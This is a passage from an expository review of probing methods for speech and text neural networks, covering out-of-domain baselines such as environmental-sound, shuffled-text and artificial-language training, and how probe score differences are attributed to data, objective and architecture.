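After 100,000 training steps, the Dutch models generally represented all nine structures better than the baseline did. One exception was the sixth transformer layer of HuBERT's first round, which did no better than the baseline on part of speech or grammar. For grammar, de Heer Kloots and colleagues also compared the models' trees with a chain of words. The Dutch models' trees were closer to the true parse trees than to the chain, while the environmental-sound model's trees were closer to the chain. This supports Orhan and colleagues' result in a second language and with a human voice. A model trained on environmental sounds can presumably detect the pauses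 between phrases too, so pauses alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

The tests of meaning are less conclusive. The text-based vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling. Words with similar spellings, which often sound alike, can therefore have similar vectors even if their meanings are unrelated. De Heer Kloots and colleagues removed the most obvious confounds by comparing words only within one part of speech and leaving out pairs of the same word, but they warn that some information about form may remain.

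The homophone test raises a similar problem because it assumes that both members of a pair sound the same. Many of the pairs are forms of one verb, such as *aanbelanden* and *aanbelandden* (the present and past tense of "to end up"), or the singular and plural of a noun. Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026), in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, examined 14,000 examples of English homophones such as "wait" and "weight" from television news. They found consistent differences in pronunciation, even after controlling for duration, and could partly predict them from the words' meanings in context. If Dutch homophones differ in the same way, a model could separate them by sound. The non-speech baseline accounts for differences that any network trained on sound would detect, but training on speech may also make a model better at detecting fine differences in pronunciation.

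### Learning curves against a baseline

Checkpoints show when a difference between two models appeared. In the wav2vec 2.0 model, the match with MFCCs rose steeply over the first 10,000 steps and then stayed nearly level. The Dutch model overtook the environmental-sound model at about 10,000 steps on phones and most other linguistic structures, but only at around 25,000 steps on part of speech and 50,000 on grammar. Comparing the two models at 20,000 steps would have suggested that training on speech teaches a network no more about parts of speech or grammar than training on other sounds does.

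The curves also show whether training was long enough. When de Heer Kloots and colleagues continued training to 200,000 steps, most scores hardly changed, but the grammar score kept rising in every model they tested. The gain over the baseline at 100,000 steps is therefore probably a fair estimate for phones and words but an underestimate for grammar.

A speech model that overtakes the baseline late may have begun learning earlier. The environmental-sound model already gets many grammatical links right from word order alone, so a speech model has a higher score to beat on grammar than on a task where the baseline stays near zero. For example, it might begin learning about grammar at 20,000 steps but not overtake the baseline until 50,000.

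The same caution applies to studies of the order in which structures appear. De Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each score and marked the training step at which the model reached 95% of its highest score. Acoustics came first and grammar last in wav2vec 2.0 and in HuBERT's first round of training. Orhan and colleagues fitted similar curves to an English model and found that phonemes came first, then a partial rise in word meaning, then grammar. Each stage took roughly ten times as much training data as the one before.

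These curves describe the whole score, including the part the model could have learned from other sounds. In Orhan and colleagues' study, most of the word-meaning score seems to come from acoustic cues, so the model may be learning the sounds of words, rather than their meaning, before grammar. They say that the order of meaning and grammar remains unresolved. Subtracting the baseline's score at each checkpoint before fitting the curve would show when the domain-specific gain appears.

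Such a subtraction would need more baselines than the Dutch study has. Its only non-speech model is a wav2vec 2.0, so the comparison with HuBERT changes both the data and the training objective. The result at HuBERT's sixth layer could mean that the layer learned little about grammar from the first round of training on Dutch. It could also mean that the objective makes the layer worse at grammar whatever the data. A HuBERT trained on environmental sounds would separate the two explanations, because it would score lower still if the second were right. Using the second round of training wouldn't separate them, because that round also changes the training targets. The study also has only one run of the baseline, and a small change in the height of either curve can considerably shift the step at which the two cross.

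De Heer Kloots and colleagues also didn't test a model trained on another language, so their results can't separate learning Dutch from learning about speech in general. The 2025 study *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* gives some idea of the difference. It tested whether 50 common Dutch words formed clusters and whether distances between words matched those in Dutch fastText vectors. The English model did significantly better than the non-speech one, although few of the words resemble English ones, and the two models with Dutch in their training data did better still. The study suggests that the English model outperformed the non-speech one because it represents the acoustic differences between the Dutch words more clearly, not because it recognises them.

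Some of the 2026 study's gain for words therefore probably doesn't depend on Dutch. How much of the gain for grammar depends on Dutch is unknown, but Orhan and colleagues' French model matched the parse trees of English sentences only about as well as it matched a chain of words, which suggests that training on another language contributes little. Checkpoints of English wav2vec 2.0 models are public, so researchers could run all nine Dutch tests on them and see how long the Dutch models take to overtake the English ones.

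## Text models trained on scrambled or artificial text

A speech model trained on traffic noise can still take in a spoken sentence, because both are waveforms. A text model trained on piano music has no useful vectors for English words, so a researcher can't simply give it English sentences and train a probe. Other languages and computer code are less foreign, but they share much of what a probe looks for. German has nouns and verbs, and Java programs have nested structure. An out-of-domain baseline for text therefore depends on what the researcher wants the training data to lack:

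| What the data lack | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | English with the words of each sentence shuffled | Which words occur together |
| Word order and co-occurrence | Words drawn at random by their frequency in English | Word frequencies |
| Meaning | Sequences of numbers generated by a rule | Whatever statistics the rule produces |
| Natural language | Music, computer code | Repetition, nesting and other structure |
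| The target language | Text in another language | What languages have in common |
| One construction | English without any sentence containing "let alone" | Nearly everything else |

### Shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on English books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. They shuffled each sentence once, leaving no word in its original place. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together. For another version, they drew words at random from the whole corpus, which also destroyed information about which words occur together. They trained three models of each kind, all with the same architecture, amount of text and training settings.

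They first fine-tuned the models, which means training all the weights further on labelled examples of a task, here in normal English. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Random weights | Random words | Shuffled sentences | Normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 62.2 | 66.9 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 65.7 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
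| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | 56.6 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, pretraining on shuffled sentences lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa's success comes largely from learning which words occur together, not from learning grammar. However, the models could still learn about word order from the fine-tuning examples. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled those too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks, so the small drop is partly due to what the models learned during fine-tuning.

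Probes on the frozen models avoid this problem. Sinha and colleagues used the ten sentence tasks from Conneau and colleagues, with activations from the last layer. Six of the results, in per cent, were:

| Probing task | Random words | Shuffled sentences | Normal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is in the sentence | 36.6 | 64.0 | 31.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 71.3 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
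| Singular or plural object | 66.6 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 61.5 | 70.9 | 78.3 |
| Whether two adjacent words were swapped | 57.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Whether two clauses were swapped | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.9 |

Normal word order in pretraining matters a great deal for the two tasks about swapped words and clauses, where the shuffled model does hardly better than the one trained on random words. It matters very little for identifying the number of the subject. The shuffled model beats the normal model by 32 points on identifying words, but the normal model may hold this information in lower layers, which the probes didn't examine. The gap therefore probably doesn't mean that training on normal text makes a network lose the information.

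When a non-linear probe predicted parse trees for news text, it got 87.0% of the links right with the normal model, 79.4% with the shuffled model and 80.1% with the random-word model. Random words contain no grammar, so the random-word model's score must come mostly from the probe's training and from the words and positions that the network passes on. A test without a probe separated the models much better. Sinha and colleagues checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct singular or plural verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, while guessing would give 50%.

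The probing experiments did not include an untrained model, although the fine-tuning experiments did. The probing results therefore show how much a model gains from training on text in normal word order instead of shuffled text, but not whether training on shuffled text is any better than leaving the weights random.

### What shuffling leaves behind

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, probed the same models for word order. A linear probe predicted which of two words came first in a normal sentence from their activations. With 10,000 training examples, its accuracy was 80.4% on the normal model and 71.8% on the shuffled one. It scored 50.2% on a model without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each word's place in the sentence.

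These scores alone don't show that the shuffled model learned anything about order. An untrained RoBERTa also adds a different vector at each position, which a probe might be able to read, but Ravishankar and colleagues didn't test an untrained model. The position embeddings are better evidence. They start out as unrelated random vectors, but after training on shuffled text, the vectors for nearby positions resembled each other. The model had learned which positions were near each other, even though the words in them were in random order.

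The main reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. If the tokenizer splits "unhelpfully" into "un", "help" and "fully", those three pieces stay next to each other and in order wherever the word lands in a shuffled sentence. A model that has to predict a masked "help" therefore benefits from looking at the positions on either side.

Scrambled sentences also keep some of their word order by chance, mainly when they are short. If every word of a four-word sentence moves to a new place, an average of 30% of neighbouring pairs remain adjacent and in order. In a 20-word sentence, about 5% do.

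The last clue is sentence length, which remains even when researchers shuffle word pieces instead of whole words. Long and short sentences tend to use different words ("thank", for example, is common in short ones), and only long sentences have a fortieth position. The model can therefore learn which words tend to appear in which positions. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this on small models. When they shuffled words across the whole corpus, the position embeddings stayed unrelated to one another. When they drew words from one distribution for short sentences and another for long ones, the embeddings became related again.

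A model trained on shuffled sentences still learns to use neighbouring positions, which helps when a probe gives it normal sentences. It is therefore not a baseline without word order, and subtracting its score probably underestimates what word order contributes to the target model. Shuffling after tokenization removes the largest source of leaked order information. Removing the clue from sentence length is harder, because shuffling across the whole corpus also destroys the information about which words occur together.

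The size of the underestimate depends on the task. When Ravishankar and colleagues probed for grammatical links, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words. They also fine-tuned the models on tasks that depend more on context, such as deciding who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which requires knowing who explained the theory to whom. On such sentences, the normal model was 73.5% accurate and the shuffled one 62.9%. This gap of 10.6 points is much larger than the average of 3.3 points that Sinha and colleagues found.

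### Music, code and artificial languages

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, found a way around the missing vocabulary. They trained LSTMs on music, Java code or other data, froze the recurrent layers, and then trained new word vectors for Spanish. Their measure was perplexity on Spanish text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next word))

A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better.

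| Data used to train the recurrent layers | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally frequent | 514 |
| Random words, with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of numbers | 171 |
| Crossing pairs of numbers | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

In the artificial languages, every number occurs twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. The pairs are either nested, as in 5 8 8 5, or free to cross, as in 5 8 5 8. The crossing language differs from random words with Spanish frequencies only by pairing each item with a partner, yet this pairing cut perplexity by about two thirds. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that much of the benefit comes from learning to look back for a related item. The amount of data can't explain why music and code did better than random words, since the music had 23 million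 tokens and the code 9.5 million, compared with 100 million random words.

However, they trained their "random" baselines on random words and did not include an LSTM with random weights. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) included one in a similar experiment on English in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*. They trained small LSTMs and transformers on 12.8 million artificial sentences, froze the weights, and then trained new English word vectors. Networks trained on independently drawn words did worse than networks with random weights, and the gap was larger for LSTMs.

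This happens because no word in such data helps to predict another, so training does not reward keeping the context and may teach the network to discard it. Ri and Tsuruoka confirmed this by using a linear probe to identify neighbouring tokens in random sequences. The probe recovered less from networks trained on independently drawn words than from untrained ones. The drop from 493 to 256 in Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's results therefore probably exaggerates how much music helps compared with no training.

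The same problem can affect probing. Suppose a probe scores 60% on an untrained network, 50% on one trained on random words and 80% on the target model. The domain-specific gain, measured against the random-word network, would be 30 points, more than the 20 points that all of the target's training added. A baseline corpus needs some structure, or the network trained on it may score lower than an untrained one.

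How much structure is enough depends on the property. One of Ri and Tsuruoka's languages gave every sentence s a random "topic" vector c and every word w a fixed vector v, and drew words with probability

p(w | s) ∝ exp(c_s · v_w)

In one artificial language, words with similar vectors tend to occur together, but in no particular order. Models trained on it predicted the next English word better than models with random weights, but were no better at parsing English sentences. Training on pairs of related tokens did improve parsing, and nested pairs helped more than crossing ones.

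Studies disagree on whether nesting matters in general. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found no difference between nested and crossing pairs in LSTMs. When each pair consisted of two different tokens, Ri and Tsuruoka's transformers reached a perplexity of 160.6 with nested pairs and 175.7 with crossing ones. But *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023), a later study of transformers, reported the best results with crossing relationships.

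### Probing a frozen model and training it further

A probe tests a network without changing it. The experiments with music and artificial languages instead measure transfer, which is how useful a network's weights are after further training adapts it to language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky limited this training to the word vectors. Fine-tuning changes far more of the network, so the score mainly shows whether pretraining provided a good starting point.

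Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, pretrained a small RoBERTa on various data and fine-tuned it on six English tasks. Without pretraining, the average score was 61.6. Pretraining raised it by 20.5 points when the data was English, by 14.7 when it was Kannada (a language of southern India), and by up to 14.5 when it was pairs of matching numbers. The best model pretrained on numbers therefore scored almost as high as the one pretrained on Kannada, although it had seen no human language before fine-tuning.

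Models can also rank differently on transfer and probing. Of the networks Ri and Tsuruoka trained on artificial languages, those trained on nested pairs transferred best, but they didn't always retain the most information about neighbouring tokens.

Some of what transfers is very simple. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained 127-million-parameter transformers in two stages. After the first stage, they replaced the tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, then trained the models on English. After 10 million words of the second stage, models first trained on other English text had up to 45% lower perplexity than models that started from random weights. The reduction was up to 37% for models first trained on Turkish, 35% for German and 11% for a language of crossing brackets.

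They traced most of the English model's advantage to an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that completes repeated patterns. Given "a b c a b", one head records at each position which token came before it, and a later head uses this record to find and copy the "c" that followed the first "b". Putting only this circuit and the first layer into a random network recovered 79% of the gain after 30 million words. A version they built by hand, without copying any trained weights, recovered all of it. The circuit works for any tokens and contains no knowledge of grammar or meaning.

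The advantage also faded as the networks that started from random weights formed their own circuits. After 100 million words, a first stage on brackets was more useful than one on English. A transfer result therefore depends on how much further training the network gets, and a gain doesn't show that the network had learned anything about language. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) attributes the benefit of music to structural features such as hierarchy and long-distance links. Music is also repetitive, so it would be worth checking how much of the benefit comes from an induction circuit.

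### English, code and brain recordings

The closest match to the speech experiments comes from Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, who trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a text model with twelve layers. Five trained on simple English stories and five each on Python, C, assembly language and machine code. All of them used one tokenizer, built from all five kinds of data, so every model could take in English sentences without new word vectors. Parra then used linear maps to predict people's brain activity as they read or heard English, much as Millet and King did for speech. These are the average correlations over all layers:

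| Brain dataset | Untrained | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 (reading sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (reading sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 (listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 (reading word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the first two datasets, the English models scored higher than the code models, which did about as well as untrained ones. Without the untrained baseline, the code models' positive scores might have been taken as evidence that training on code makes a network more like the brain. On the other two datasets, the English and code models did not differ significantly.

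Every English model beat every untrained one on the first two datasets, but with only three untrained models, the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The corpora were also imperfectly matched. In the same number of updates, the models trained on Python went through their data 6.8 times, while those trained on assembly covered only about a third of theirs. The Python files also contained some English, in names and quoted text that made up 23% of their characters. This English should help the models trained on code, so it can't explain why those trained on English did better.

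Parra also trained three models on each altered version of the English stories. Shuffling the words within sentences lowered the score on Pereira-243 by 0.004, and swapping words for others of the same part of speech lowered it by 0.007. Neither drop was statistically detectable. Replacing each content word with an invented one throughout the corpus didn't lower the score at all. The benefit of English training on this dataset therefore seems to depend little on word order or on the familiar forms of words.

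An earlier study shows why the shared tokenizer is useful. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared text models with models trained to fill in masked parts of protein sequences, and found that the correlation with brain activity disappeared in the protein models. The architecture and objective were similar, but a vocabulary designed for proteins may represent English sentences poorly, so the low scores could partly reflect the input rather than what the models had learned.

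### The cost of a matched model

An out-of-domain baseline takes about as much compute to train as the target model, and a study needs several to measure how much results vary between runs. Sinha and colleagues trained each model on 64 GPUs for up to 72 hours, so three runs of each of their seven versions took up to about 97,000 GPU-hours. Fittschen and colleagues' models are about the same size, but a run on 100 million words took 40 minutes on one GPU, and all the runs for their paper took about 250 GPU-hours. Most of the difference comes from the amount of text. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, needs about a hundred times as much compute. Outside researchers often can't retrain a large model even if they have the money, because many developers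 don't release the training data.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, reported that training a one-billion-parameter model on a formal language first let it reach the same loss on English with 33% fewer tokens. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) points out that this result rests on a single run.

Small models make it possible to compare many more training conditions. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) used 124 versions of a corpus of about 5 million tokens. Most versions were scrambled in different ways, and the study used two architectures and five random seeds. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on nine languages and on altered versions of each. Both studies measured how well the models learned to predict the text, but probing such models would take little extra work.

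Small models can also serve as baselines when trained on text that lacks only the structure in question. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) removed every sentence with the construction "let alone" from a corpus, retrained small models on the rest, and tested which sentences the models preferred. A probing study could use the same models to check whether information about the construction depends on being trained on examples of it, with the rest of the training data almost unchanged.

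Fine-tuning a large trained model on scrambled text is cheaper than training a baseline from scratch, but the resulting model can't replace that baseline, because it learned normal English first and may keep much of that knowledge. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters to see whether they could learn scrambled languages. With one fixed way of shuffling, perplexity was 58% higher than on normal English for GPT-2 but only 37% higher for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

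Researchers can avoid some of the retraining by using public models. Sinha and colleagues released their shuffled models, so Ravishankar and colleagues could probe them without repeating the training. Pretraining checkpoints are available for much larger models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, trained linear probes on seven checkpoints of OLMo 3, mainly the 32-billion-parameter version. But because all the checkpoints come from training on the same data, they can't show which property of the data raised a probe's score.

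Repeated training runs of smaller public models help show how much of a difference between models could be due to chance. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared 50 Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes, that differed only in their random seed. On a measure of how much attention each part of a text receives, agreement between one run and the average of the other nine was 0.78 for models with 14 million parameters and 0.95 for those with 160 million. Researchers could train the same probe on all ten runs of one size and check whether the gap between a target model and its baseline is larger than the spread in probe results across those runs.

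## From a difference in scores to a claim about its cause

Suppose a probe labels speech sounds with 91% accuracy on a speech model and 82% on the same architecture trained on environmental sounds. A researcher who concludes that training on speech contributed nine points is relying on three premises:

1. The models differ only in the factor that the claim names, here the kind of sound in the training data.
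2. The score measures the same thing in both models.
3. Differences between scores add up, so each factor makes a contribution that doesn't depend on the others.

If all three are true, the difference in scores equals that factor's contribution. Significance tests don't check any of them, because they only show whether a difference is larger than chance variation would produce.

### Models that differ in more than one way

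Information about phonemes and words falls off sharply in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, but mostly doesn't in those of HuBERT. Several studies had suggested that the training objective was an important reason for this difference. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) tested this explanation.

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in three main ways. For each masked frame, HuBERT predicts a label from the full set, whereas wav2vec 2.0 distinguishes the correct label from a sample of incorrect ones. HuBERT's labels stay fixed during each round of training, while wav2vec 2.0 learns its labels as it trains. HuBERT also trains in more than one round, each starting from new random weights.

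Huo and Dunbar built a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's objective. They trained this version and the ordinary one for two rounds each, which gave them four models. Like Pasad and colleagues, they used canonical correlation as their measure. Results differed greatly between rounds but little between objectives. In both first-round models, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its initial level. In both second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Speaker information showed the reverse pattern, dropping in the last layers only in the second round.

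A second round also means more training, so Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT combined. This model still resembled the first-round models. Their untrained HuBERT couldn't have identified the cause, because it differs from every trained model in all these respects at once.

Between the two rounds, the labels changed from 100 clusters of MFCCs to 500 clusters of activations, so the number of clusters could also have affected the results. The correlation with words rose again in a third round that kept 500 clusters, which suggests that the number isn't the whole explanation. Huo and Dunbar compared only one model of each kind, and they limit their conclusion to HuBERT-like models and to phonemes, words and speakers.

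Whether this counts as an effect of the objective depends on how "objective" is defined. Huo and Dunbar use the term for the form of the loss and treat the labels as a separate factor. Someone who counts the labels as part of the objective could describe the same result as a large effect of the objective.

The cause of a difference in scores is harder to isolate when the models were trained on different kinds of data. Speech differs from environmental sound in its pauses, frequency range and repetition, and no natural recording matches speech in everything except phonemes. A modest claim doesn't require such a recording. A researcher can match the amount of audio, add a closer baseline such as a model trained on another language, and attribute the difference to training on the speech corpus rather than the environmental sound corpus. The scores still don't show which feature of speech was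 responsible.

### Equal scores from different information

A probe can reach the same score on two networks in different ways. For example, it may memorise individual words on an untrained text model but use similarities between words on a trained one. Speech models and music models can both get positive scores for word meaning just because related words sound alike.

The probe may also suit one network's activations better than another's. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, trained five text models on the same data in six languages. When they probed for English parts of speech, a masked language model like BERT scored 37.9% and a model that predicts the next word scored 69.1%. When they fine-tuned the whole networks, the masked model reached 96.0% in English, and it generally ranked first on this task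 across the languages. They probed only the last layer and used the same learning rate for every model. The 31-point gap may therefore reflect that layer and that probe more than what the models learned from the two objectives.

A defender of the second premise can define the score as how well this kind of probe, with this many labelled examples, predicts held-out labels from this layer. The premise is then true of any study that treats its networks alike. This is a good defence, but it limits the conclusion to how easily a probe can read the property. It follows from the scores that training on speech made phonemes easier for a linear probe to read, but claiming that training taught the network phonemes also requires evidence that the probe relied on phonemes, such as a test on words or speakers the probe hasn't encountered.

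### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Adding up differences is harmless as arithmetic, because the steps from chance to the target model always sum to the whole. It is less clear what the size of each step means. Suppose a probe that separates two equally common kinds of speech sound gives these results:

| Network | Accuracy | Gain in points | Errors | Cut in errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
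| None (chance) | 50% | – | 50% | – | – |
| Untrained | 70% | 20 | 30% | 40% | 0.85 |
| Trained on non-speech | 82% | 12 | 18% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Trained on another language | 88% | 6 | 12% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Target model | 91% | 3 | 9% | 25% | 0.32 |

The fifth column shows what share of the remaining errors each step removes. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

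The first step is nearly seven times as large as the last in points, but only 1.6 times as large as a percentage cut in errors. The last step, from another language to the target language, makes up 14% of the gain over the untrained network in points and 22% in log-odds. The percentage cuts in errors don't sum to the total cut, so the shares of errors that remain after each step have to be multiplied. The target model makes 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.30 times as many errors as the untrained network.

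Gains in points shrink near the top because few errors are left to remove, and the highest achievable score may be below 100%. If 6% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe would score about 94%. Measured from that ceiling, avoidable errors would fall from 44% at chance to 24%, 12%, 6% and 3%. Each of the last three steps halves them, so training on the target language would be more than a minor refinement.

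All these scales agree that each network beats the one above it in the table. They disagree only about how the gains compare, and this can reverse a conclusion. An example comes from physics, where Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, probed networks that classify the tracks of charged particles in a gas-filled detector. These are linear probes' accuracies on a task with three classes:

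| Architecture | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.09% | 97.82% | 6.73 | 76% |
| PointNet-style | 99.79% | 99.99% | 0.20 | 95% |

Training raised the ResNet's score by over 30 times as many percentage points as the PointNet's, but it removed a larger share of the PointNet's errors. Each test set had about 6,900 tracks, so the PointNet went from about 15 errors to about one, and a few difficult tracks could change its 95% reduction considerably. The networks are so close to a perfect score that neither figure is a good measure of what training added.

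Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Geoff Loftus explained that stretching or squeezing the scale can remove many differences between two effects. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) builds on his paper. A difference survives every such change only if an effect switches direction, for example if training raises the score of one architecture and lowers that of another. Ceiling effects are the most visible case of this problem, which arises because researchers rarely know how the score relates to the quantity they care about.

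The choice of measure can also make an untrained network look better than it is. Wheeler and colleagues found that, in all 16 of their comparisons with a linear probe, replacing a constant guess with an untrained network raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) more than training did. On one task with two almost equally common classes, always guessing the more common class gave a macro-F1 of 0.34 and the untrained ResNet gave 0.51, but coin flips would give about 0.50. The constant guess was 51.7% accurate, the untrained ResNet 52.1% and a trained one 62.7%, so the untrained ResNet contributed almost nothing on this task.

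The right scale depends on the question. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company whose mentoring scheme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site. The scheme prevents more resignations on site but a larger share of them among remote staff, so which group should get mentors depends on what the company wants. Similarly, accuracy suits a question about how many sounds a system would label correctly, and bits suit one about how much uncertainty the activations remove. Rohrer and Arslan recommend showing results on several scales when more than one is defensible, which in a probing study means adding one column to the results table.

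Researchers can also lower the scores by making the task harder, giving the probe fewer labels, or, as in the HuBERT study of stops, keeping fewer dimensions. This makes room for differences to appear, but it also changes what the score measures.

### Objective and data together

Even with a perfect scale, the effect of one factor may depend on another. Suppose a study trains one architecture with two objectives on two kinds of sound. One objective is to give altered versions of a clip the same representation, as in BYOL-A, and the other is to predict masked stretches, as in wav2vec 2.0. The probe's accuracies are:

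| Objective | Environmental sounds | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Match altered clips | 70% | 74% |
| Predict masked stretches | 76% | 90% |

The score rises from 70% to 90% after two changes, one to the data and one to the objective. If the researcher changes the data first, they attribute 4 points to speech and 16 to the objective. If they change the objective first, they attribute 14 points to speech and 6 to the objective. Both splits add up to 20 points, and the scores give no reason to prefer either. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in financial forecasting, where every order of changes accounts for the whole gap but divides it differently.

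A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives speech (4 + 14)/2 = 9 points and the objective (16 + 6)/2 = 11. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) recommends Shapley values because they remove the dependence on order and still account for the whole difference. But the average can hide opposing effects. If speech raised the score by 10 points with one objective and lowered it by 10 with the other, its Shapley value would be zero, the same as if it had no effect at all. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) therefore reports each Shapley value alongside the effect of making that change alone and the loss from leaving it out of the full set. For speech, these are 4 and 14 points. With only two factors, publishing all four scores is simpler.

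Most studies can't do this because they lack the top-left cell. They have the target model and an out-of-domain baseline with the same objective, which fill the bottom row, and some also have a model trained on speech with another objective. Hardly any have a model trained with that other objective on the out-of-domain data. De Heer Kloots and colleagues, for instance, had wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Dutch and on environmental sounds, but their HuBERT models were all trained on Dutch.

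The score is 90% with both speech and the masked objective. It falls by 14 points to 76% without speech, and by 16 points to 74% without the masked objective. A researcher also needs the score with neither to tell whether the two factors contribute separately. If that score were 60%, they would, because the two losses would add up to the total loss of 30 points. It is 70%, so 10 points come only from having speech and the masked objective together.

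Real interactions of this kind seem to occur. In Li and colleagues' study, the encoder–decoder model trained to translate scored 92.2% on English parts of speech, while the one trained to repair damaged text scored 78.9%. Among models with a single stack of layers, one trained on sentences followed by their translations scored 63.0%, below the 69.1% for ordinary next-word prediction. Li and colleagues conjecture that the best objective depends on the architecture. They call the evidence tentative because they trained each model only once, and the objectives also differed somewhat between the two architectures. In Huo and Dunbar's complete two-by-two design of four models, the objective had little effect in either round.

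A full design with two settings each for architecture, objective and data requires eight kinds of model, or 24 training runs if each is trained three times. Stating the condition in the claim requires fewer runs. For example, "With the masked objective, training on speech added 14 points" relies only on the bottom row and is true whatever the missing cell contains.

### Two senses of what the architecture contributes

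An untrained network's score is what the architecture yields with random weights. Researchers often describe this score as the architecture's contribution, but the architecture also limits what the network can learn, and an untrained baseline doesn't measure that.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* compares a left-to-right language model, which never has access to the next word, with a bidirectional model of the same total width. Both were trained on the same 63 million sentences. The left-to-right model scored 84.9% on supertags at its best layer and the bidirectional model scored 93.1%, so reading in both directions added about eight points in trained networks. The trained left-to-right model even scored slightly below an untrained network that read in both directions.

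The two senses can give opposite rankings. If training raises one architecture from 70% to 80% and another from 55% to 92%, the first contributes more with random weights, but the second lets the model learn more. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports a milder case in vision networks, where some architectures, such as ResNets, matched brain activity better before training but lost much of their lead as the others trained.

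Architecture can still matter even when an early lead fades. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) compared trained vision networks while holding other factors constant, and found that architecture had the strongest influence on which brain-like properties they showed. This kind of comparison measures what an architecture allows a network to learn.

Splitting the target model's 41 points above chance into 20 for the architecture and 21 for training is therefore misleading, because the 21 points also depend on the architecture. A different architecture might have gained 5 or 30 points from the same training.

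### When training lowers the score

Training changes a network to reduce its loss, and information that doesn't help with this can become harder to read. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* also tested autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input sentence. The second layer of one autoencoder scored 70.2% on parts of speech after training on 63 million sentences, compared with 90.5% for the second layer of an untrained network. This autoencoder had no attention, so its decoder received only the encoder's final state. Each state probably had to carry much of the sentence so far, leaving less room for the current word. A version with attention scored 89.4%.

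The loss of speaker information in HuBERT's later rounds has a similar explanation. Huo and Dunbar point out that the first-round labels come from MFCCs, whose design helps separate what someone says from who is speaking. Each training recording also has only one speaker, so the network never compares voices within a recording. The objective doesn't reward the network for keeping speakers apart in its last layers.

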